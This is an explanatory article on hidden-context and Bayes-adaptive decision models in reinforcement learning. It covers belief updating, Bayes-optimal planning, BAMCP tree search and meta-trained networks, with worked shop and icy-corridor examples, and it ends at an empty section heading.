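# Treating a Changing Environment as a Hidden Context: Hidden-Parameter and Bayes-Adaptive Decision Models

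## What does it mean to treat a changing environment as a hidden context?

A hidden-context model describes a decision problem in which an unobserved quantity, the context, determines how the environment currently behaves. The context might be the weight of an unfamiliar tool, the state of a market, or the tastes of a customer using a website. An agent (any program or machine that chooses a sequence of actions) has to infer the context from what follows its actions, while still trying to act well. Work on such problems began in control theory around 1960 and now continues mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) mentions applications including web services, medical decisions and the transfer of skill between related tasks.

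### Markov decision processes and drift

All the models below extend the Markov decision process (MDP), which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in 1957. In the form that Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give it, an MDP has these parts:

- a set of states s, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
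- a reward, possibly random, for each action in each state;
- probabilities for the starting state.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

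The theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the probabilities are stationary, meaning they stay the same at every step. Drift, any change in the environment's dynamics or rewards over time, breaks stationarity.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use an online shop as their running example. The state is what the shop knows about a visitor, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is the profit. Suppose the shop can advertise either a coat or a lamp and earns the same profit on each sale. Normally, the coat advertisement leads to a sale with probability 0.10 and the lamp advertisement with probability 0.04. Then a rival cuts its coat prices, and the probability for the coat drops to 0.02 while the probability for the lamp stays the same. A policy fitted to the old data keeps advertising coats and makes half as many sales as it could.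 The recorded state has not changed, because visitors have the same ages and baskets as before.

More data of the same kind does not help. If the shop pools equal numbers of visitors from both periods, the coat averages 0.06 sales per visitor, still more than the lamp, so the fitted policy advertises coats to everyone. A shop that knew which period it was in would sell 0.07 items per visitor. The recorded states do not include the period, so no single MDP over them can represent it.

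### Planning for the worst, or inferring the context

One response is to plan for the worst case. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, a fixed and often infinite set of environments, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces this model, called a robust MDP, to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The set usually reflects uncertainty due to limited data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of all transition probabilities within a distance ε of an estimate from a finite record of past transitions.

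The alternative is to give each possible context c a probability p(c) in advance, the prior, and to let the agent revise these probabilities as it acts. If V(π, c) stands for the expected return of policy π in the environment that context c produces, the two responses differ in a single operation:

- robust planning picks the π that maximises the minimum of V(π, c) over all c in the uncertainty set;
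- planning with a prior picks the π that maximises the sum of p(c) · V(π, c) over all c.

In the second formula, the policy can depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards, so it can adapt. The policy that maximises the sum is the Bayes-optimal policy. Its value includes the benefit of what the agent will learn along the way.

If the two contexts are "normal times" and "price war", the robust shop advertises only lamps. It sells 0.04 items per visitor in both contexts, and advertising coats would lower its sales in a price war. A shop with a fifty-fifty prior starts with coats, because it expects to sell 0.06 per visitor. Advertising coats also helps it identify the context, since sale rates of 0.10 and 0.02 are easy to tell apart after a few dozen visitors. If it finds itself in a price war, it switches to lamps. If the context then stays the same for a long time, the shop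 sells close to 0.10 items per visitor in normal times and close to 0.04 in a price war.

The gain depends on having probabilities to average over. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes robust planning as an option when they are unavailable, and its drawback that the policy may perform worse in the great majority of cases in order to guard against a very unlikely one.

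### Four formal models

Several research groups have turned the idea of a context into a formal model, and the differences between their definitions matter later.

The contextual MDP is the most general of these models. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines it as a set of contexts and a mapping from each context to an MDP, where all the MDPs share the same states and actions. The word "context" comes from contextual bandits, a simpler one-step problem in which the agent sees the context before it chooses. In a contextual MDP the context may be visible or hidden, and the paper mainly covers the hidden case. The context stays constant during an episode, which is one run from start to finish, such as one customer's visit. Between episodes it may change in a "random, adversarial or any other fashion", so the definition does not require a prior over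 contexts.

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) models related tasks whose dynamics differ, such as swinging bats of different lengths, lifting cups with different amounts of liquid, or driving cars that handle differently. A small vector of hidden parameters θ affects the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a, θ). At the start of each task, θ is drawn at random from the prior and stays fixed until the next task, and the agent knows when a new task begins. The reward function is the same for every task. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) lets the rewards vary too. Its agent infers a learned stand-in for θ, which need not equal the true parameters or even have the same number of dimensions.

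A latent MDP has a finite set of contexts, consisting of M MDPs with mixing weights w₁, …, w_M. At the start of every episode, MDP m is drawn with probability w_m. The agent does not observe which one was drawn.

In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the hidden context is the entire transition function, rather than one of a short list of possibilities or a few parameters. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) expands the agent's state to include its history, or equivalently its current beliefs about the dynamics. The prior determines how this enlarged state evolves, so the unknown MDP becomes a known but much larger one, and the learning problem becomes a planning problem.

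| Model | What the context is | Discrete or continuous | Fixed within an episode? | Prior over contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual MDP | an index, seen or hidden, that selects an MDP | either; finite in the main analysis | yes | not required |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | a short vector of parameters in the dynamics | usually continuous | yes | yes |
| Latent MDP | the number of one MDP on a list of M | discrete | yes | yes, the mixing weights |
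| Bayes-adaptive MDP | the whole transition function | continuous | yes, and across episodes too | yes |

As the fourth column shows, all four models in their original form let the environment differ from one use to the next but not change in the middle of an episode. This includes the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its usual prior gives some probability to every possible table of transition probabilities, but each of those tables stays fixed over time. Later versions let the context change during an episode. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026), for instance, covers a simulated runner in a wind whose strength varies during the run.

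### One family under many names

Once they have a prior and a hidden context, all of these models are special cases of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent does not see the state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and must act on the history of those observations. A hidden-context problem fits this form if the state includes the context, so that the full state is the pair (s, c) and the agent sees only s. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) does this for the latent MDP, where the hidden state consists of the visible state, the last reward and the index of the current MDP.

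Hallak and colleagues consider the translation into a POMDP correct but wasteful, because POMDPs are too general to capture what is special about a constant context. If the context never changes, the enlarged state space splits into one part per context, with no transitions between parts. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris similarly describe their model as a POMDP with two extra restrictions that make inference easier. Once θ is known, what remains is an ordinary MDP, and the hidden part of the state has no dynamics of its own.

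Kwon and colleagues report that the latent MDP had already appeared under the names hidden-model MDP, multitask reinforcement learning, contextual MDP, multi-modal MDP and concurrent MDP. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) adds the multi-environment MDP, which is also a set of possible environments, one of which is selected before the start and then stays fixed. A reader who searches for only one of these names will miss most of the literature. The names are not exact synonyms, though. In a contextual MDP in the original sense, an adversary may choose the contexts, in which case there are no mixing weights.

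The idea is older than these labels. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace it to Feldbaum's 1961 work on dual control, a branch of control theory that explicitly represented uncertainty about a system's parameters, and they cite Åström's 1965 paper among the origins of the POMDP. Feng and colleagues cite a 1965 work by Martin as the earliest on Bayes-adaptive MDPs. For decades the obstacle was computation. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* called the exact problem intractable and proposed an approximation. Duff's doctoral dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), then developed computational procedures for the Bayes-adaptive model, and later surveys usually cite it for that model.

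### Prior, belief and support

The prior is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible contexts, and to how they change, before it sees any evidence. The belief is these probabilities updated on the agent's history. By Bayes' rule, the belief in a context is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed history under that context.

The support of the prior is the set of environments to which it gives positive probability. (With a continuous prior, every single point has probability zero, so the support is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability.) Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, so an environment that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the agent observes.

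A prior can therefore be wrong, or misspecified, to two degrees. In the mild case, the true environment is in the support but has the wrong probability. Evidence can correct this if the agent's actions produce any. Suppose times are normal, but the shop puts 90 percent probability on a price war and expects only a few more visitors. It will advertise lamps, which sell equally well in both contexts, so it will never learn that there is no price war.

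In the severe case, the true environment is outside the prior's support. Suppose the shop has its fifty-fifty prior over normal times and a price war, but news of faulty wiring stops all lamp sales and coats sell with probability 0.03. The shop starts with coats and sees a sale rate much nearer to the 0.02 of a price war than to the 0.10 of normal times, so it becomes confident that there is a price war. It switches to lamps and sells none. This does not change its belief, because both contexts predict the same lamp sales. A robust shop whose uncertainty set held the same two contexts would have made the same mistake of offering lamps from the first visitor on.

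### The question

Inference helped the shop a great deal when the true context was one of its two, but not at all when it was a third. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) formalizes the connection between the two responses. It shows that, for certain classes of POMDP, an adversary that picks at random from a fixed set of environments is equivalent to one new POMDP of the same class. Adding probabilities to a list of environments turns it into a single problem that an agent can plan for, but doesn't add any environments to the list.

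Guez and colleagues describe Bayes-optimal behaviour as the best course of action for an agent "with respect to its prior belief". This description leaves open how the policy performs in an environment the designer did not foresee. Still, a prior can cover a continuum of parameters or every transition table of a given size, so it may include far more environments than a designer would want to list and guard against individually.

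A method's coverage is the range of environments in which its guarantee or good performance holds. Does an agent that infers its context have wider coverage than one that plans for the worst environment in a fixed uncertainty set, or does the support of its prior limit coverage in the same way, by leaving some environments out?

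## How does an agent infer the context and plan with its belief?

The shop in the price war changed its advertisements after a few dozen visitors, and it stopped learning once it showed only lamps. Both behaviors follow from how an agent updates its belief and plans with it. Updating takes one line of arithmetic when there are only a few possible contexts. Planning takes a lot of computation, and most of the research has tried to reduce it.

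### Updating the belief

Let b(c) be the agent's current probability for context c, and suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities P_c and reward probabilities R_c that each context would produce. It takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Its new belief is

b′(c) = b(c) · P_c(s′ | s, a) · R_c(r | s, a) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all contexts, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Kwon and colleagues give this rule for the latent MDP. Their first belief combines the mixing weights with the probability of the starting state under each MDP.

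The agent doesn't need to store its history, because the best course of action depends only on its current state and belief. In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) apply this to a doctor treating a new patient, whose response depends on physiological parameters that nobody can observe. They consider only a finite list of possible parameter values, partly because exact beliefs over continuous parameters are often intractable.

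For example, a robot has to cross a building many times, and each time it can take a corridor or a detour. The corridor floor is either dry or icy and never changes. The robot cannot see which it is, and its prior probability for ice is 0.05. It gets through the corridor with probability 0.8 if the floor is dry and 0.2 if it is icy. Getting through earns a reward of 1, and a failed attempt earns nothing. The detour always earns 0.3.

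The update is easiest to compute with odds, the probability of ice divided by the probability of a dry floor. A failure is four times as likely on ice as on a dry floor, so each failure multiplies the odds by 4. Each success divides them by 4. The prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. One failure raises them to 4/19, a probability of 4/23, or 0.17. If the next three attempts also fail, the probability of ice rises to 0.46, 0.77 and then 0.93.

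Because a success cancels a failure, the belief depends only on the net failures (failures minus successes). Ten crossings can produce 59,049 different histories of successes, failures and detours, but at most 21 beliefs. The detour gives a reward of 0.3 on either floor, so taking it leaves the belief unchanged.

### Planning over states and beliefs

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The Bayes-adaptive version makes the belief part of the state. Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, write it as

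V\*(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V\*(s′, b′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The term P(s′ | s, a, b) is the average of the contexts' predictions, weighted by the belief, and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen s′. If the rewards also depend on the context, R(s, a) becomes a weighted average too, and the sum runs over rewards as well as next states, since a reward is then evidence. In the corridor the reward is the only evidence.

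Using b′ on the right-hand side makes the policy Bayes-optimal. An agent that replaced b′ with b would plan as if it would never learn anything.

The equation contains no bonus for exploring, yet its solution explores when exploration is worthwhile. For any fixed policy π, the expected return is Σ b(c) · V(π, c), which is linear in the belief. V\* is the maximum of these linear functions at each belief, so it is convex. Under Bayes' rule, the probability-weighted average of the possible new beliefs equals the old belief. Because V\* is convex, its average value at the new beliefs is at least its value at the old one. The difference is the value of information.

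It is zero if the action produces no evidence, as with the detour. It is also zero if one policy is best at every belief the observation could lead to, because V\* is then a straight line over that range. So a Bayes-optimal agent gives up reward for an observation only if some possible outcome would change what it does later.

Guez and colleagues add that, averaged over the prior, the Bayes-optimal policy cannot do better than an agent that knows the true dynamics from the start and acts optimally.

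### When to give up on the corridor

If the agent's belief in ice is b, the corridor's expected reward is 0.8 − 0.6b, which exceeds the detour's 0.3 as long as b is below 5/6. If the first three attempts fail, the belief is 0.77 and the corridor's expected reward is 0.34. After a fourth failure, the belief is 0.93 and the expected reward is 0.24. A one-step planner, which compares only the next rewards, therefore switches to the detour after four failures.

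Like the shop that shows only lamps, the robot never returns, because the detour brings no evidence and the belief stays at 0.93. If the floor is dry, the robot now earns 0.3 per crossing when it could earn 0.8. This is rare, because the probability that failures ever outnumber successes by four on a dry floor is (0.2/0.8)⁴, or 1 in 256.

A robot that solves the Bayes-adaptive equation with γ = 0.95 makes a fifth attempt, although the attempt's expected reward is 0.06 lower than the detour's. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.24, and success lowers the belief in ice back to 0.77. At that belief, using the corridor until the evidence turns against it yields about 1.93 more than taking the detour for good. Discounted and weighted by the probability of success, this gain is 0.95 × 0.24 × 1.93, or 0.44, which is much larger than the 0.06 loss. After a fifth failure the belief is 0.98. A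 sixth attempt would lose 0.09 and the chance of recovery would add only 0.08, so the robot takes the detour.

The switch point has a closed form. Let T be the number of attempts until the net failures rise by one, and let x be the expected value of γ^T on a dry floor. Looking one attempt ahead gives x = γ(0.2 + 0.8x²), and on ice the same quantity turns out to be 4x. The robot should keep trying while the odds of ice are below

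5 · (1 − x) / (1 − 4x).

The factor 5 is the corridor's gain over the detour on a dry floor, 0.5, divided by its loss on ice, 0.1. With γ = 0, x is 0 and the limit is odds of 5, which is the one-step planner's probability of 5/6. The limit rises to odds of about 49 with γ = 0.95 and about 229 with γ = 0.99, so the robot should keep trying the corridor for longer when future rewards count more.

An even simpler rule is to act as if the most likely context were certain. Under this rule, the robot leaves as soon as its belief in ice exceeds one half, which happens after three failures, even though the corridor still has the higher expected reward.

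| Rule | Leaves when belief in ice exceeds | Opening failures before leaving | Chance of abandoning a dry corridor for good | Average attempts before leaving an icy corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest context | 0.5 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 5.0 |
| One-step planner | 0.833 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 6.7 |
| Bayes-optimal, γ = 0.95 | 0.980 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 8.3 |
| Bayes-optimal, γ = 0.99 | 0.996 | 7 | 1 in 16,384 | 11.7 |

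The robot loses 0.1 reward on each extra attempt on ice. If it abandons a dry corridor, it loses 0.5 on every later crossing. The Bayes-optimal robot balances these losses, so it still has a small chance of giving up on a dry corridor.

### Sampling a context

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper, is a common shortcut. The agent draws one context at random from its belief, acts as if it were the true one, updates its belief and draws again. Some versions draw a new context at every step, and others keep one for a whole episode.

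In the corridor this works fairly well. After four failures the robot still draws "dry" 7 percent of the time, so it never abandons a dry corridor for good. But it takes the detour on 5 percent of its first crossings, even though the corridor is then worth 0.77 and the detour 0.3, and it learns nothing from the detour.

Posterior sampling goes wrong when the most informative action isn't the best one in any context. Suppose a sensor reading reveals the state of the floor but reduces the robot's reward by 0.05. Posterior sampling never takes the reading, because it acts as if the sampled context were true, and a robot that knows the floor has no use for the reading. Acting on the most likely context fails for the same reason. A Bayes-optimal robot with γ = 0.95 doesn't take the reading at the start either, since knowing the floor would raise its expected return by only about 0.04. It takes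 the reading after two opening failures, when the same knowledge would raise its expected return by about 0.27.

*VariBAD* (2019) compares Bayes-optimal exploration with posterior sampling in a small grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the cells where the goal could still be until it finds the goal, and from the second episode it performs as well as an agent that knows the goal's position. Posterior sampling needs six episodes to reach that performance because it picks one candidate cell per episode and heads for it, without planning a route that checks several cells. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020), which trains agents on recorded data from many tasks, likewise reports significantly better exploration than methods based on Thompson sampling.

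Posterior sampling is a sound default in simple problems but unreliable in problems with more structure. In *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021) analyse the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and A actions. They measure regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Averaged over the prior, the regret of posterior sampling after T rounds grows no faster than √(AT), so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. In zero-sum matrix games and bandits with constraints, however, they show that its regret can grow linearly with T, which means that it keeps losing reward at the same rate.

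### Why exact planning is hard

The corridor is easy because a single whole number summarises the belief, but in general no such summary exists. Kwon and colleagues cite a proof that finding the exact optimal policy of a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE-hard problems are also NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm for them is known. Finding the best policy that ignores the agent's history is still NP-hard, and with M equally likely contexts, that policy is only guaranteed to earn 1/M of the optimum.

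Point-based value iteration approximates V\*. It relies on V\* being the highest of a set of straight lines, each representing one plan. The algorithm picks a finite set of beliefs, works backwards from the last step and keeps only the best plan at each belief. At any other belief, it uses whichever stored plan does best there. For beliefs spaced ε apart, episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, Kwon and colleagues give its error as at most εH² and its running time as proportional to ε^(−O(M)) · H · S · A.

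The number of contexts M is in the exponent. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 101 points for two contexts and about 4.6 million for five. With this method, each context a designer adds to the support multiplies the computation needed for planning. This is separate from the number of episodes needed to learn the contexts.

### Counts in place of a list of contexts

A Bayes-adaptive MDP has infinitely many possible contexts, so the agent can't keep a probability for each. Instead it can use a conjugate prior, which keeps its form after each update so that only a few parameters change. The usual choice for transition tables is the Dirichlet distribution, described by one count for each possible next state. If the agent observes next state i another kᵢ times, that state's count rises from φᵢ to φᵢ + kᵢ, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision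 Processes* (2025) sets out. The predicted probability of next state i is its count divided by the sum of the counts.

The enlarged state then contains the counts instead of the belief. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that the resulting MDP has infinitely many states, because the counts can grow without limit. But with a finite horizon and a given starting point, the agent can reach only finitely many of them, and an exact solution exists.

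The starting counts strongly affect how soon an agent can use what it learns. Suppose a state has 100 possible next states and the same one follows ten times in a row. If every count starts at 1, the predicted probability that it will follow again is 11/110, or 0.10. If every count starts at 0.01, so that the starting counts add up to 1, the prediction is about 0.91, even though both priors have the same support. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) notes that an action can lead to only a few states in most problems, but an agent with a plain Dirichlet prior may need many examples to learn that the rest are unlikely. The paper suggests sparse priors as a remedy.

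In the plain version, each state-action pair has its own counts, so what the agent learns in one place doesn't carry over to another. A robot that slipped in one corridor would learn nothing about the next. To carry knowledge over, the agent needs a prior that links the places, and such priors usually have no simple update rule.

### Tree search from the current belief

Guez and colleagues don't compute values for every belief. Their algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), looks ahead only from the current state and belief. It builds a tree of possible future histories from thousands of simulations. Each simulation works as follows:

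1. Draw one table of transition probabilities from the current belief.
2. Start at the current state and move down the tree. At each node, choose the action with the highest Q + c√(log N / Nₐ). Q is the average return of earlier simulations that took the action there, N is the number of visits to the node, and Nₐ is the number of times simulations chose the action there. The second term favours actions that few simulations have tried.
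3. Use the drawn table to pick each next state.
4. On reaching a new node, add it to the tree and finish the run with a simple default policy.
5. Update the averages along the path with the return.

BAMCP samples from the belief only at the root of the search tree, because updating the belief at every node is slow for any but the simplest priors. This is provably enough, since the simulations that reach each node already have the mixture of contexts that Bayes' rule gives. In the corridor example, if 1,000 simulations all try the corridor first, about 950 draw a dry floor and 50 an icy one. Of these, 190 dry and 40 icy simulations fail, so the proportion with ice at the node "one failure" is 40/230, or 0.17, which matches the belief from Bayes' rule. After a second failure, 38 dry and 32 icy simulations are left, and the proportion with ice rises to 32/70, or 0.46.

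This works only if the action chosen at a node doesn't depend on the context drawn for that simulation. BAMCP meets this condition because it averages over all the draws. Posterior sampling instead picks the best action for a single draw.

Guez and colleagues also draw each transition probability only when a simulation needs it, which made the search 35 times faster on a maze with 264 states. In that maze, where a robot collects flags, BAMCP earned a total reward of 965 over 20,000 steps, compared with 818 for the best earlier result in their comparison. On a 10-by-10 grid it earned 32.7, and the next best method earned 21.8. BAMCP could also plan on an infinite grid where the chance of a reward in a cell is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Each observation on this grid gives evidence about a whole row and a whole column, and there is no simple way to update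 the belief. BAMCP has to solve that inference problem only at the root of the search tree.

BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal choice as the number of simulations goes to infinity. However, Guez and colleagues note that its regret has no finite-time bound and that the search can miss a good policy for a long time if that policy lies in a region of mostly low rewards. BAMCP also needs a great many simulations to choose between options of nearly equal value. In one of their tests, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. Given a belief equivalent to 17 successes and 19 failures, the gamble gives 0.47 on average. With γ = 0.95 it is still the better choice because of what the agent learns, but its total value is 10.088, compared with 10.084 for the sure reward.

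### Planning with a fixed belief

An agent can reduce computation by holding its belief fixed while planning. It solves the resulting ordinary MDP, acts, updates the belief and plans again. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) call this planning in the mean MDP. In the corridor, it gives the same behaviour as the one-step planner, including the permanent departure after four failures. To avoid such traps, many algorithms add a reward bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes. Kawaguchi and Araya-López object that these algorithms tend to work only with carefully tuned settings and that some explore too much despite good prior knowledge. Guez and colleagues found that one of them needed a different bonus on every test problem.

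Ma and Lee instead replace the reward with (1 − u) · r + u · E, where r is the expected reward under the current belief, E measures how uncertain the agent is about the outcome, and u is E divided by its largest possible value. When uncertainty is high, the agent largely ignores its unreliable estimate of the reward and seeks information. As evidence accumulates, it shifts to seeking reward. In any MDP with S states and A actions, the regret after T steps is at most on the order of √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, plus a term that matters only early on. For long runs, no algorithm can do much better.

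The bound holds for every environment of that size and for a broad class of priors, so it covers far more environments than any list of contexts could. However, it requires the dynamics to stay fixed, and this coverage comes with regret that grows with the number of states and actions.

### Learned models with a context

Tables don't work for a robot arm, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris instead wrote the change in the state as a weighted sum of unknown functions that all tasks share, with the weights as the context. They gave each function a Gaussian-process prior, which assumes that the function is smooth, so nearby inputs have similar values. Once the agent has learned the functions from earlier tasks, it needs only a few observations of a new task to estimate its handful of weights.

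Neural models use the same idea, with a network that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and a learned context vector. Feng and colleagues contrast these models with the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which does not represent the context explicitly. Models with an explicit context learn faster when a few numbers account for the differences between environments.

Another option is to keep several neural models and a belief over them. Earlier work represented uncertainty as a distribution over the weights of one network, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a shift towards beliefs directly over the dynamics. In *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2024) train K networks on the same recorded data, each with different starting weights and a different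 order of examples. The belief starts at 1/K for each network, and the agent updates it with the same rule as for a finite list of contexts. This in effect turns an unknown continuous environment into a latent MDP with K contexts.

Chen and colleagues couldn't use root sampling. In a continuous space, no two simulations reach exactly the same next state, so every node would have only one visit. The standard remedy is to add new next states slowly and send most simulations back to existing ones. Next states then no longer occur with the frequencies that the drawn model implies, which breaks the sorting of simulations that BAMCP relies on. Chen and colleagues therefore update the belief at every node, which takes little compute because the belief consists of only K numbers.

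They tested the method on simulated control of a tokamak, a nuclear fusion device, where the task was to make three quantities follow given targets. A standard method that gave all the networks equal weight scored −71, where 0 is perfect. Adding the belief update improved the score to −28, and adding the tree search brought it to −21. Most of the gain thus came from the belief update, although the scores are averages over only three training runs and three tasks.

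The K networks learn from the same data, so they can all be wrong in some regions. The belief then favors the least wrong network and cannot show that none is adequate. Chen and colleagues lower the reward wherever the networks disagree about the value of an action, and removing this penalty reduced average performance on their standard benchmark. The penalty brings some planning for bad cases back into a Bayesian method.

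### Tree search on tasks with several stages

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) applies tree search to tasks such as "reach one place, then a second, then a third" or "reach the goal and never enter a certain area". It translates the task into an automaton, a machine whose state records how much of the task the agent has completed. It then searches over combinations of physical state, belief and automaton state. On a 10-by-10 grid with slippery floors, the belief consists of Dirichlet counts. In the continuous problem of balancing a pole on a cart, it is a set of probabilities over several neural networks.

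They compared their method with one that learns action values directly and has no model of the environment. On the task with three places in order, both methods eventually succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, but the Bayesian method needed 75 training episodes and the other needed 125. On the task with an area to avoid, the Bayesian method succeeded 99.4 percent of the time after 75 episodes, and the other succeeded 96.8 percent of the time after 125. On the pole task, both reached the maximum score, the Bayesian method in 160 to 180 episodes and the other in 220 to 250. Since the other method lacked both a model and a belief, these differences don't show how much the Bayesian part contributed.

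Tracking the automaton state during search had a larger effect. Ordinary BAMCP, which ignores that state, completed the three-place task only 8 percent of the time after the same 75 episodes. Reaching the second place has value only if the robot has already been to the first, and ordinary BAMCP did not record whether it had.

More planning doesn't always help, either. In *VariBASed*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) combine a belief produced by a neural network with a planner that simulates many futures in parallel and repeatedly discards the unpromising ones. On a grid with unknown rewards, raising the number of simulated futures from 8 to 32 and the search depth from one step to four clearly improved the agent. When the task was to find the best value of an unknown function, going from 8 to 32 futures at a depth of one step made the agent slightly worse. They suspect that the noise from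 few simulations had led the agent to collect more varied data during training.

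## How do trained networks learn this inference, and is it really Bayesian?

BAMCP and the other planners do most of their computation while the agent acts. The alternative is meta-training, which does the work in advance by training one neural network on many environments until it can adapt to a new one from its own history, with no further change to its weights. The training distribution is the set of environments sampled during training, together with how often each is sampled.

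### Meta-training step by step

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. Draw an environment at random from the training distribution, without showing the network which one it is.
2. Clear the network's memory and let it act in this environment for a fixed number of episodes, together called a trial. At each step the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward and a signal if the episode has ended.
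3. Add up the discounted reward over the whole trial.
4. Adjust the weights by ordinary reinforcement learning so that high totals become more likely.
5. Go back to step 1.

Step 3 makes exploration worthwhile. Because the network is trained on the reward from every episode in a trial, a poor first episode matters little if it reveals how to do well in later ones. This requires the network's memory to persist between the episodes of a trial and to be reset between trials, when the environment changes.

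### Why the training distribution is the prior

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why such a network should behave as if it were programmed with Bayes' rule, even though it isn't. Over many trials, the average return of a policy π approaches Σ p(c) · V(π, c), where p(c) is how often the trainer draws environment c. Planning with p as the prior maximises the same sum, so a training run that reaches the best possible score has found the Bayes-optimal policy for p.

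The argument is easiest to follow for prediction. Suppose the network has to predict what it will observe, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If P(τ | c) is the probability of a sequence τ in context c, the expected loss of a predictor π is

−Σ p(c) · P(τ | c) · log π(τ), summed over c and τ.

The context appears only in the product p(c) · P(τ | c), which sums over c to P(τ), the overall frequency of τ in training. The loss is lowest when π(τ) = P(τ). A predictor that matches these overall frequencies also matches the frequency of each continuation after any given history, which equals the average of the contexts' predictions weighted by the belief.

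In the corridor, for example, the first attempt fails in 230 of 1,000 training runs, as in BAMCP's simulations. The floor is dry in 190 of these runs and icy in 40. The second attempt succeeds in 152 of the dry runs and 8 of the icy ones, or 160 of the 230. A network with the lowest possible loss must therefore predict success with probability 0.70 after one failure, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

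If the trainer makes half the floors icy instead, 100 dry runs and 400 icy runs fail on the first attempt, and 160 of these 500 succeed on the second. The best prediction of success after a first failure is now 0.32. The two networks trained on the same two floors and differed only in the proportions, so the trainer sets the prior by choosing the training environments and how often each one appears.

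Ortega and colleagues also show that the ideal predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the context by at most log(1/p(c)), where p(c) is the context's prior probability, however long the sequence. This limit is 3.0 for a context that makes up 5 percent of training and 13.8 for one in a million, so the extra prediction loss is small even for very rare environments. If the trainer never draws a context, p(c) is zero and there is no limit. The limit applies to predictions and not to rewards, so it would not have helped the shop that stopped showing coats.

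All this assumes that the true environment belongs to the training distribution, that the network can represent the ideal solution, and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call the last assumption very strong. In the worst case, the number of different histories the network must learn to handle grows exponentially with their length. The task is easier when many histories require the same response, as in the corridor, where only the net number of failures matters.

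### Recurrent memory

Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step. No part of this memory is labelled as a belief, so the network has to learn its own way to summarise the evidence.

They tested the network on bandits whose success probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1. They mainly compared it with the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for bandits with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, although they had to approximate the index. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the network earned an average total reward of 6.7, and the Gittins index earned 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, well below the Gittins index at 463.7 but above Thompson sampling at 427.2.

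When the same network was trained to copy the choices of the Gittins index, it matched the Gittins score, so the network was large enough but reinforcement learning had not found the best weights. On small random MDPs, too, the network beat every reference method with 10 episodes per environment but fell behind the best of them with 100.

### An inferred context vector

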